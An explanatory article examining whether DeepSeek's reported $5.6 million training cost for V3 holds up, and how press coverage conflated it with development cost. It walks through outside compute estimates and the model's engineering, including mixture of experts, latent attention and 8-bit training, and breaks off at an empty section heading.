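# DeepSeek-V3 and R1: can a lean AI lab reach the frontier cheaply?

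## What DeepSeek released and what people concluded

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. In December 2024 and January 2025 it released two large language models, V3 and R1, whose test results came close to those of the best American systems. DeepSeek put the price of V3's final training run at $5.576 million. American technology companies were spending billions of dollars on AI at the time, and many people concluded that a small group of engineers could now match the leading laboratories for a few million dollars. Whether they were right bears on how many organisations can build the most capable AI systems and how easily such a project could escape notice.

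### The company

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023. His earlier company, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund that uses machine learning to choose its trades. It bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. According to *DeepSeek Debates*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer funded DeepSeek because outside investors saw no business model in it. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 in January 2025 and rejected the common press description of the company as a "side project".

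Liang had described DeepSeek in much the same way. In May 2023 he told a Chinese journalist, Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that venture capitalists wanted a quick route to commercial products and that DeepSeek meant to put research first. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in a July 2024 interview, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*; the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. He said that his researchers were mostly fresh graduates, late-stage PhD students and people a few years out of university, and that nobody on the team behind his previous model had returned to China from work or study abroad. DeepSeek was lean in that it had far fewer people and less money than the leading companies, but that does not mean it was poor.

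### How a language model is made

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them with a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions. The result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

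The parameters start as random numbers, and training gives them useful values. The first and usually largest stage is pre-training. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over all the training text, which for V3 came to 14.8 trillion tokens. By the end, the network had learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of mathematics, because all of these help with predicting text.

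A pre-trained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes three stages that followed V3's pre-training. DeepSeek first extended the length of text the model can take in at once, to about 32,000 tokens and then to about 128,000. It then used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. These three stages took only a small part of the chip time used to train V3.

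All this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia first designed them to draw video games, but they also suit neural networks because they do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. The best ones cost around $40,000 each, according to *How did DeepSeek build its AI with less money?* (2025), a New York Times explainer published by The Star. Training a large model takes thousands of them running for weeks or months. They constantly pass results to one another, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China under the 2022 US export rules. Engineers measure this work in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

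Training a model produces a very large file of parameters, or weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, keep the weights of their main models on their own servers and charge customers by the token for access. DeepSeek also sells access, but its models have "open weights", meaning that it publishes the files and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. This made DeepSeek's claims about its models' ability unusually easy for outsiders to test, but the files contain no record of what DeepSeek spent to develop them.

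### From V2 to the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek first drew attention in May 2024, mostly in China, when it released a model called V2 and charged 1 yuan per million tokens. The interviewer in ChinaTalk put that at about one-seventieth of the cost of GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models. Zhipu AI cut one of its prices within days, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed, setting off a Chinese price war. Liang said he had not expected this, and that DeepSeek's price still left a small margin above its costs. In the same interview, he estimated that the best Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of that gap to the design and training of the models and half to the use of data, and said DeepSeek aimed to keep narrowing it.

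V3's parameters appeared online on 25 December without documentation, and a day later DeepSeek (2024) announced the model and published the technical report. The company judged V3 comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest models then on sale. It also calculated the cost of the training run by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price.

Specialists noticed that number at once. The programmer Simon Willison found it by far the most interesting detail in the paper. In *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, Willison (2024) compared V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours with the 30.8 million that Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model. He concluded that a training budget of under $6 million was now enough to produce a model that ranked among the best of 2024. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wrote that this level of ability was supposed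 to need closer to 16,000 GPUs. Karpathy called V3 a highly impressive piece of engineering under constraint, if it held up in further testing.

Then nothing much happened for almost a month. Stock markets did not react to the report, although anybody could read it.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had previewed in November. R1 is a reasoning model, a model trained to write out long working before it answers. OpenAI had announced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, only the previous September. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1" in mathematics, code and reasoning. It released the parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them, and charged $2.19 per million output tokens.

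The public came to know DeepSeek through a free phone app, released on 10 January. Fortune (2025) reported that the app had 1.6 million downloads by 25 January, and on Monday 27 January it passed ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's US store. News reports differed on which model the app used. A Reuters report published by Geo News, *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025), named V3, while Fortune named R1.

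That same Monday, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%, cutting its value by about $589 billion. The closing figures in Channels TV's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025) show that the selling was concentrated among suppliers of AI's chips and electricity. The chip company Broadcom lost 17.4%, and Constellation Energy, which was planning power stations for AI data centres, lost more than 20%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, while the Dow Jones index of large American companies rose 0.7%. Kahn (2025) traced the panic to the belief that V3 and R1 rivalled the best American models at a fraction of the training cost, and that Nvidia might sell fewer chips if good models needed far fewer of them. Art Hogan, a market strategist at B. Riley Wealth, called the reaction "shoot first, ask questions later".

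President Trump called DeepSeek's arrival a "wake-up call" for American industry. The investor Marc Andreessen called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the US government in 1957.

### How $5.6 million came to stand beside billions

CNBC's *DeepSeek’s hardware spend could be as high as $500 million* (2025) reported that by the end of that week, much of the industry and Wall Street had focused on one number, $6 million. News coverage gave the number a different meaning from the one it had in the technical report.

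In an article sent out on 27 January and carried by many outlets, the news agency AFP presented the cost of one training run as the cost of developing the model. The version that ran as Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) reported that DeepSeek "said it spent only $5.6 million developing its model", and called this "peanuts" next to the billions that American technology giants had invested in AI. DeepSeek's engineers had given $5.576 million as the cost of V3's "official training" and stated in the next sentence that this left out earlier research and trial experiments.

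The billions on the other side of the comparison are also a problem, because they covered data centres, chips and staff for every model and service a company runs, including some it had not yet built. AFP's article also mentioned a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure in the United States, which Trump had announced the week before. A fair comparison would set one final training run against another, or one company's total spending against another's. The Star came much closer to this when it reported that V3's cost in "raw computing power" was about a tenth of Meta's. It also reported that the $6 million covered only the final version of the system.

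A second mistake was to attribute V3's cost to R1, a more impressive model. McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, reported that DeepSeek said it had made R1 in two months for under $6 million, some 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost OpenAI. This at least compares one model with another, and it implies that o1 cost very roughly $120 million to $200 million. But the two months and the $6 million are for V3. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3 and, as Patel and colleagues pointed out, did not say in its R1 paper how much computing the extra training took.

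Low prices probably added to the confusion. From February, V3's output was to cost $1.10 per million tokens, while Anthropic charged $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Users think of a model as cheap if it costs little to run, and can easily assume that it also cost little to make. The investor Gavin Baker, whom McKenna quotes, thought the important fact about R1 was that it cost 93% less to use than o1, but he called the $6 million price tag wildly misleading.

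### Three claims

Reporters and investors were running three different claims together:

1. The final training run for V3 cost about $5.6 million.
2. A lab can build a model like V3 or R1 on a small total budget.
3. A small actor can reach the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given date, or even pass it.

Each could be true while the next is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

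The claim about the training run depends on how many chips ran for how long, what an hour of chip time was worth, and whether a model of V3's size could have processed 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months on that hardware. DeepSeek published the model's design and the size of the cluster, so outsiders can check much of this without taking the company's word for it.

Checking the claim about the budget requires something closer to a set of accounts, because development cost includes the experiments, failed attempts, data, salaries and use of the hardware as well as the final run. Liang drew this distinction in 2023, before V3 existed. He told Yu that replicating an existing model was very cheap, since one could work from public papers and code and train it in a few tries, but that research needed "all kinds of experiments and comparisons" and so more computing power and better people.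 Baker made the same point about R1 in January 2025. He accepted that a $6 million run could train a model of that quality, but only at a lab that had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and had much larger clusters to draw on.

Judging whether a lab has reached the frontier requires side-by-side tests of rival models, along with their release dates, because the frontier moves. Even complete cost figures can't settle the question. GPT-4o had been on sale for seven months when V3 matched it. A lab that cheaply reproduces last year's best model has done something useful but may never catch up. How it got there also matters, because a developer that learns from the leaders' models and published methods might come close to them without being able to overtake them.

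A "small" lab can mean one with few people or one with little money. DeepSeek was plainly small in the first sense, with about 150 staff, but it had a wealthy hedge fund behind it. If V3 and R1 did reach the frontier, that would be evidence about what a small team can do with good funding, but much weaker evidence about what one can do without it.

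## How the $5.6 million figure is calculated

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed price of $2 per hour. The number of hours is a factual claim that outsiders can test fairly well, but the price is a convention, and a different one would have changed the total.

### Hours and price

The table below reproduces the breakdown in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and adds the cost at half and at double the assumed price.

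| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour (DeepSeek's figure) | Cost at $1 an hour | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | $2.664 million | $10.656 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million | $0.119 million | $0.476 million |
| Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 5,000 | $0.010 million | $0.005 million | $0.020 million |
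| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | $2.788 million | $11.152 million |

Pre-training is 96% of the total. DeepSeek reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on its 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days. The table's pre-training entry is exactly 14.8 times 180,000, so DeepSeek probably calculated it from the rate instead of adding up logged hours. In that case, it leaves out any time lost to hardware failures. DeepSeek describes the training as remarkably stable, with no rollbacks, but gives no figure for such losses.

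Going by the batch sizes in the technical report, the middle stage covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pre-training text, yet it took 4% of the chip time. A language model compares each token with the ones before it, so longer passages require more arithmetic per token. Post-training would have occupied the whole cluster for only about two and a half hours.

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster and used an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to convert GPU time into dollars. An owner's cost per hour depends on what the chips cost, how many years they last and how much of that time they are in use. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) puts the cost of a GPU at about $10,000 a year, mostly for the purchase, and adds that full operating costs might raise this by 50% to 100%. With that increase, the cost is between $1.70 and $2.30 an hour, so DeepSeek's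 assumption was reasonable. Even at $4 an hour, the run would cost $11.2 million, so the choice of price can't account for the gap between DeepSeek's figure and the billions that reporters compared it with.

Besides earlier research, the total leaves out the extra training that produced R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000.

### Whether the chips could have done the work

Soon after R1 came out, the research group Epoch AI checked the GPU-hour figure with a calculation that anyone can repeat. It starts from the amount of arithmetic the training needed, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as a multiplication or an addition.

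When a token passes through the network, each parameter in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. The software then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. Training therefore needs about six FLOP per parameter per token. V3 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts of which only a few work on each token, so only the 37 billion parameters in use count:

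6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The next step is to divide by the chip time. The 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training come to about 9.6 billion seconds:

3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 9.6 billion seconds ≈ 340 trillion FLOP per second for each chip

Epoch AI put the H800's top speed at 1,500 trillion FLOP per second. By that figure, the run used about 23% of the chips' theoretical capacity, a share engineers call utilisation.

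Comparing the claimed GPU-hours with the chips' maximum speed would tend to reveal a false figure. At full speed without a pause, the run would have taken about 610,000 GPU-hours, so any lower claim would have been impossible. DeepSeek claimed more than four times that minimum. If the true figure were ten times the published one, with the same model and the same amount of text, utilisation would have been about 2%. DeepSeek's engineers would have wasted nearly all of the time on chips that they could not easily replace.

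Epoch AI considered the published hours "if anything high" for such a model and found it more puzzling that the run had cost so much. It attributed the high cost to time lost passing data between chips, since the parts of a mixture-of-experts model sit on different chips.

The 23% depends on which top speed is used. Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek had the slower, plug-in-card version of the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from DeepSeek, describes the faster server version. Apart from its links, that version differs from the H100 mainly in having weaker high-precision arithmetic. Nvidia gives the H100's top speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion with the more precise 16-bit ones. Using these speeds, Epoch AI's method gives 17% for 8-bit and 35% for 16-bit. V3's training used mostly 8-bit arithmetic, with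 16-bit or longer numbers for the sensitive parts.

Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 39% to 44% for the same run, because they measure against the 16-bit speed and also count the work of comparing tokens with one another, which the rule of six leaves out. Their figures equal 385 trillion to 432 trillion FLOP per second for each chip.

Meta's chips ran at about the same speed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models (2024)* reports 380 trillion to 430 trillion operations per second per chip for Llama 3.1 405B, using 16-bit numbers, and Meta later reached 390 trillion with 8-bit numbers on a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. DeepSeek's claim requires its engineers to have been about as good as Meta's at keeping chips busy. That is easy to believe, though it was an achievement, because DeepSeek had slower links between chips and a more awkward kind of neural network.

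DeepSeek's numbers also agree across documents. According to the technical report, each training step for most of the run processed 15,360 passages of about 4,000 tokens, or about 63 million tokens in total. Five months later, Zhao and colleagues reported that a step took 19.9 seconds. That works out to 273 billion tokens a day, a rate at which 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days. Both documents come from DeepSeek, so the agreement shows only that the company's account is consistent.

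### Estimates from outside DeepSeek

Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, approached the question from general formulas for the cost of any language model. His method ignores DeepSeek's reported speed and starts from the shape of the network. For each token, the training arithmetic is roughly

L × (36d² + 6nd)

where L is the number of layers in the network, d is the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token, and n is the length of the passages in the training text. V3 has 61 layers and a d of 7,168. Press took n to be about 32,000 and arrived at 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations for the whole run. On chips doing 300 trillion operations a second, he estimated, this would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours and cost $2.9 million. He called the match with DeepSeek's 2.8 million hours "remarkably good" and put the difference in dollars down to the price per hour.

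The match is partly luck, because two errors in Press's estimate partly offset each other. V3's pre-training used passages of about 4,000 tokens, so his value for n makes the estimate too high. He also counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, whereas chip makers count two, which makes the estimate too low. Correcting both gives about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, at his assumed chip speed, 3.4 million GPU-hours, 27% above DeepSeek's figure for pre-training. That is still close for a formula that doesn't account for DeepSeek's software, and it rules out a run ten times larger.

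Nvidia has since provided a better test in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Its engineers ran V3's design on 1,024 H100s and measured 1,412 tokens per second on each chip. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.9 million GPU-hours, about 9% more than DeepSeek reported.

This was a speed test rather than a full training run, and the engineers forced the work to spread evenly across the parts of the network, which does not happen with real text. They used a communication library that DeepSeek had published, so they benefited from some of its engineering, but the machines and measurements were Nvidia's. DeepSeek was slightly faster even though its chips had slower links. It had written its software from scratch and fitted the model to its own cluster, while Nvidia was testing a general-purpose package and acknowledged that its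 settings might not be the best possible.

### The case for doubting the figure

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) notes that some people questioned whether DeepSeek's training numbers were reliable. According to Epoch AI, one of the main reasons was that V3 seemed too good for the amount of computing used to train it. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much and did considerably worse on tests. Skeptics reasoned that if ability depends on computing, V3 must have used more than DeepSeek reported.

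Epoch AI replied that developers get more out of the same amount of computing as their methods improve. Llama 3 70B lacked many of the design features that DeepSeek built into V3, and Epoch AI suspected that DeepSeek's training text was better too. It found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs.

Sceptics infer the amount of computing from V3's test scores, which is much less direct than counting operations. V3's design is a convincing part of the explanation for its ability, since DeepSeek published the design and others can test it. The quality of the training text may be another part, but that is a guess. V3 might also have learned from the outputs of other companies' models, which would help to explain its ability without making the GPU-hours false.

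The count is only as reliable as its inputs. Outsiders can check one of these, the size of the model, and Epoch AI did so from the configuration file published with the parameters. V3 has 58 layers with 256 selectable experts in each, and every expert contains three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers. Together these make about 653 billion parameters, nearly all of the 671 billion that DeepSeek reported. The model uses eight of the 256 experts for any one token, plus one that is always on. Anyone who ran the model could have found out if DeepSeek had misstated these figures.

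The published files cannot confirm the number of training tokens, because they do not record how much text DeepSeek used or how many times the model went through it. GPU-hours rise in direct proportion to that number. If the true count was twice the published 14.8 trillion, pre-training took 5.3 million GPU-hours and cost $10.7 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI thought the published count reasonable for a model of this size, but a doubled count would not have been implausible either, since Meta used more than 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4.

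But DeepSeek could not have concealed a very expensive run by understating the token count. At the same speed and price, a $100 million pre-training run would have required nearly 280 trillion tokens, about nine times the 30 trillion that Meta cited.

The figure could still be correct if DeepSeek owned far more than 2,048 chips, because a company can use a small part of its stock for one run. A larger stock would be relevant only to V3's development cost.

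### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

V3's training run is usually compared with that of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, and Willison makes the same comparison. Llama's training took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, according to Meta's figures in *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue. That is 11 times V3's total and would cost about $62 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

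| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training arithmetic per token | 250 billion FLOP | 2,448 billion FLOP |
| Speed of each chip (FLOP per second) | 385–432 trillion | 380–430 trillion |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | up to about 16,000 H100s |
| GPU-hours | 2.79 million | 30.84 million |

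Almost all of the difference comes from the arithmetic per token. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses every parameter for every token, and it needed nearly ten times as many operations as V3 for the same text. The chips in the two clusters worked at about the same rate, so DeepSeek saved money mainly by designing a model that needed less computing.

This saving matters only if V3 is as good as Llama. DeepSeek compared the two models after pre-training and found V3 ahead on most tests. V3 scored 61.6 to Llama's 49.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 87.1 to 84.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama did better on some tests of reading and common sense, including RACE-High, where it led 56.8 to 51.3. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but the gaps in mathematics and code are wide, and there is little sign that V3's lower cost made it less capable.

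Sanderson and colleagues treat the elevenfold gap as a rough measure of how much computing power can be replaced by better methods. They warn that the two models differ in their chips and in several design features, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of any one difference. For the mixture of experts alone, they prefer an estimate of about sevenfold, from an earlier experiment that compared models with equal arithmetic per token.

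The comparison also depends on Meta's choice of a dense model. Meta switched to mixture-of-experts models for Llama 4 in 2025, and the chip time fell sharply. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, another catalogue page with Meta's figures, lists 2.38 million H100 GPU-hours for pre-training Llama 4 Maverick and 5.0 million for Llama 4 Scout. OpenAI reported 2.1 million for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card (2025)*. The figures for Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, each for a single training run, are slightly lower than DeepSeek's, and two of the largest American developers published them within eight months of V3's release.

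## The engineering that made the V3 run cheap

The mixture-of-experts design accounts for most of the saving in V3's run, but it can leave parts of the network almost unused, and it makes the chips spend a lot of time passing data to one another. DeepSeek's engineers put much of their effort into these two problems.

Like other large language models, V3 is a stack of layers. It has 61, each with two parts. The first, attention, combines information about a token with information about the tokens before it. The second, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately and contains most of the model's parameters.

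### Mixture of experts

V3's experts are small feed-forward networks that replace a single large one, and a component called a router picks eight of a layer's 256 experts for each token. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains that having more total parameters lets the model absorb more knowledge in training, while the computation per token depends only on the experts in use.

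One more expert, the shared expert, processes every token. It can learn common patterns, so the others, the routed experts, can specialise.

V3 has nine times as many parameters as Qwen 2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but needs less computation per training token. Zhao and colleagues put the figures at 250 billion FLOP for V3 and 394 billion for Qwen. V2 had 236 billion parameters and needed 155 billion FLOP per token, so DeepSeek nearly tripled the parameter count in V3 while increasing computation per token by about 60%.

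Using only some of the experts for each token doesn't save memory, because the next token might require any of them. The chips together have to hold all 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on a machine with eight H800s.

The router works by a simple rule, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* sets out in full. When a token reaches the layer, it is a list of 7,168 numbers, *u*. Each routed expert *i* has a list of its own, *e*ᵢ, of the same length, which training adjusts along with everything else. The router multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

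sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)

The token goes to the eight experts with the highest scores. Each one's output then counts in proportion to its share of the eight scores:

gᵢ = sᵢ ÷ (sum of the eight chosen scores)

The layer adds these weighted outputs to the output of the shared expert.

### Balancing the load

That rule does nothing to spread the work evenly. An expert that does slightly better early in training receives more tokens, learns more from them and scores higher still, while others hardly learn. Uneven work also wastes chip time, because the experts are on different chips and the chips with less work sit idle until the busy ones finish.

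Developers usually deal with this by adding an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven load, to the training objective. This works, but it also pulls training away from predicting text, and a strong penalty makes the model worse.

DeepSeek used a different method, which its researchers had published earlier in 2024. Each expert has a bias, bᵢ, and the router picks the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of each underused one by the same amount. The biases affect only which experts receive the token, and the weights gᵢ still come from the original scores sᵢ.

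Suppose a small layer has four experts and sends each token to two of them. For one token, the scores are as follows:

| Expert | Score | Bias after 15 steps | Score plus bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −0.015 | 0.785 |
| B | 0.60 | −0.015 | 0.585 |
| C | 0.58 | +0.015 | 0.595 |
| D | 0.30 | +0.015 | 0.315 |

At first all the biases are zero, and the token goes to A and B with weights of 0.57 and 0.43. If A and B then receive too many tokens for 15 steps in a row and the scores stay the same, C overtakes B, and the token goes to A and C with weights of 0.58 and 0.42. A keeps the token because it was by far the best match. B was only slightly better than C, so it loses the token, and the switch does little harm to the model's performance.

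DeepSeek tested the method by training pairs of models that differed only in how they balanced the load. Each model in the larger pair had 229 billion parameters and trained on 578 billion tokens. The model with biases scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (74.5 versus 70.7), and on HumanEval, a programming test (46.3 versus 40.2). It scored slightly lower on MMLU (67.2 versus 68.3).

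A further experiment in the technical report suggests that the gain comes from a looser balancing requirement rather than from the biases themselves. The usual penalty requires a balanced load within every passage of text, whereas the biases balance it only across a whole batch of passages, which lets experts specialise in particular kinds of text. DeepSeek tried a penalty that also applied to the whole batch, using models of about a billion parameters. The prediction error was 2.253 with either this penalty or the biases, against 2.258 with the per-passage penalty. V3 itself kept a very weak per-passage penalty as a precaution.

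### Latent attention

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the attention part of every layer uses two sets of numbers from every earlier token: keys, which determine how relevant that token is, and values, which carry the information to pass on. The software stores these numbers in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them each time. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and reading it from memory can easily take longer than the arithmetic itself.

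Attention makes many of these comparisons in parallel units called heads. V3 has 128 heads, and each would normally need a key and a value of 128 numbers each, for a total of 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Multi-head latent attention, or MLA, instead multiplies the token's list by a grid of learned parameters that shrinks it to 512 numbers, and stores these with 64 more that carry the token's position. Other learned grids recover the keys and values from those 512 numbers when the model needs them.

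The cache then holds 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers. At two bytes each, that comes to 70 kilobytes per token, the figure Zhao and colleagues report. They give 327 kilobytes for Qwen 2.5 72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. Both of those models use grouped-query attention (GQA), a more common method in which several heads share one set of keys and values. In a conversation of 128,000 tokens, V3's cache would take up 9 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H800, and Llama's would take up 66.

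A larger reduction, 93.3%, was also cited in January 2025. Patel and colleagues presented it as MLA's reduction relative to standard attention. But the figure dates from the launch of V2, and according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek-V2 is a Chinese flagship open source Mixture-of-Experts model*, the comparison was with an older 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

MLA did little to reduce the $5.576 million training cost directly. In pre-training, the model processes whole passages at once and needs no key-value cache. The memory saving comes when people use the finished model, which helps explain DeepSeek's low prices.

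MLA might also have helped indirectly, if it made the model better for the same amount of training. In DeepSeek's own tests for V2, MLA did better than ordinary attention and GQA did worse, a ranking that *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) repeats without reservation. But Raschka points out that earlier experiments, including Meta's for Llama 2, had found GQA about as good as ordinary attention, and Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust DeepSeek's results.

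MLA's drawback is that recovering the keys and values takes extra arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated that attention in V3 takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the network once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 in Llama 3 70B.

### Eight-bit arithmetic

Most developers trained their models with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers, known as FP8, take half the memory and half the time to move between chips, and Nvidia's chips can multiply them twice as fast. But they are very coarse. The format DeepSeek chose has only eight values from 1 up to just before 2 (1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on). Its largest number is 448, and its smallest above zero is about 0.002.

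Software can work around the limited range by multiplying a group of numbers by a common scale before converting them, and dividing by it afterwards. This loses small values when one number in the group is much larger than the rest. If the largest is 1,000, the scale has to be 0.448 to bring it down to 448. A value of 0.001 in the same group then becomes 0.000448, which rounds to zero. In a group whose largest number is 0.01, the scale would be 44,800, and the same value would come back as 0.00098.

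DeepSeek therefore scaled numbers in small groups. Each group of 128 consecutive activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) had its own scaling factor, as did each 128-by-128 block of parameters. A very large number could then reduce the precision of only the other numbers in its group.

The way the chip adds numbers caused another problem. According to Zhao and colleagues, the H800 keeps only 13 binary digits after the point when it adds 8-bit products, so small errors build up in a long sum. DeepSeek's software moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. This fix and the previous one both take time, and Zhao and colleagues asked chip makers to build them into future hardware.

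To test whether the lower precision hurt the model's performance, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, on roughly a trillion tokens. It trained each model twice, once with mostly 8-bit numbers and once with 16-bit ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the difference in prediction error as less than 0.25% throughout, which is within the variation expected between two runs of the same model. But when the engineers used the larger 128-by-128 blocks for some of the numbers in the backward pass, the training of a 16-billion-parameter model broke down.

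This is good evidence that 8-bit training did V3 little harm, although DeepSeek never trained a 16-bit V3 for comparison. The money it saved is harder to estimate because the report doesn't give the speed of the same run in 16-bit. V3's chips worked at about the same rate as Meta's did in 16-bit training, so communication and the extra scaling work probably offset much of the doubling in speed that 8-bit training offers in theory.

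### Hiding the slow links

DeepSeek spread the 256 experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight machines, four to a chip. A token's eight experts are therefore mostly on other chips, and often in other machines. In each of the 58 layers that have experts, the software has to send the token to its experts and bring the results back.

Epoch AI worked out roughly how long this might take. Each token is a list of 7,168 numbers, at two bytes each, and eight experts need a copy:

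2 bytes × 7,168 numbers × 8 experts × 58 layers × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁰ bytes

Each of the 2,048 chips can receive about 50 gigabytes per second over InfiniBand, the network between machines. If all the traffic used this network, sending the tokens to the experts would take 11 days. The results must also be sent back, and the backward pass repeats both transfers, so these four transfers alone would take about 45 days. Epoch AI allowed for some further traffic and concluded that communication between experts could easily have taken longer than the entire 55-day run.

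DeepSeek first reduced the traffic between machines. Within a machine, the chips communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection, which on the H800 is about four times as fast as InfiniBand. When several of a token's experts are in the same machine, DeepSeek's software sends one copy over InfiniBand and passes it on over NVLink. The router also limits each token to four of the eight machines. It ranks the machines by the scores of the two best experts in each, then chooses the token's eight experts from the top four.

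Eight experts picked at random would be in about five machines on average, so sending each machine a single copy saves more than limiting the number of machines does. The software also sends tokens out as 8-bit numbers, which halves their size. By Epoch AI's method, sending four copies at 8 bits per number would cut the time spent sending tokens out from 11 days to less than three. The software still sends results back as 16-bit numbers because DeepSeek found that it needed the accuracy.

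The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the ratio of computation to the remaining communication at about one to one, so chips that did the two in turn would have spent about half their time waiting for data.

DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe to reduce the time its chips spent idle. The engineers divided V3's layers into 16 stages on different groups of chips, and each batch of text passes from one group to the next, as on an assembly line. In an ordinary pipeline, the later stages are idle at the start and the earlier ones at the end. DualPipe shortens these gaps by feeding in batches from both ends at once. It also pairs the batches, so that a chip calculates for one while it sends and receives data for the other. Zhao and colleagues reported that the remaining gaps took up 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second step. The drawback is that the cluster has to store two copies of the parameters.

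Communication also takes up some of the chip's capacity. An H800 has 132 processing units, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them to move data. Its engineers wrote parts of this code in PTX, a language much closer to the hardware than the one most programmers of Nvidia chips use. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* called this use of the 20 units the key innovation in V3's training. Zhao and colleagues saw it as a drawback because it leaves 15% of the units unavailable for computation, and they recommended that future chips have separate hardware for the job.

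DeepSeek did not publish a timing of the run without these measures, so the exact saving is unknown. But if computation and communication took about equal time, doing them one after the other would have nearly doubled the length of the run. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price, that would put the saving at a few million dollars, less than the mixture of experts saved. Without these measures, though, much of the saving from the mixture of experts would have been lost while GPUs waited for data.

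### Predicting two tokens at once

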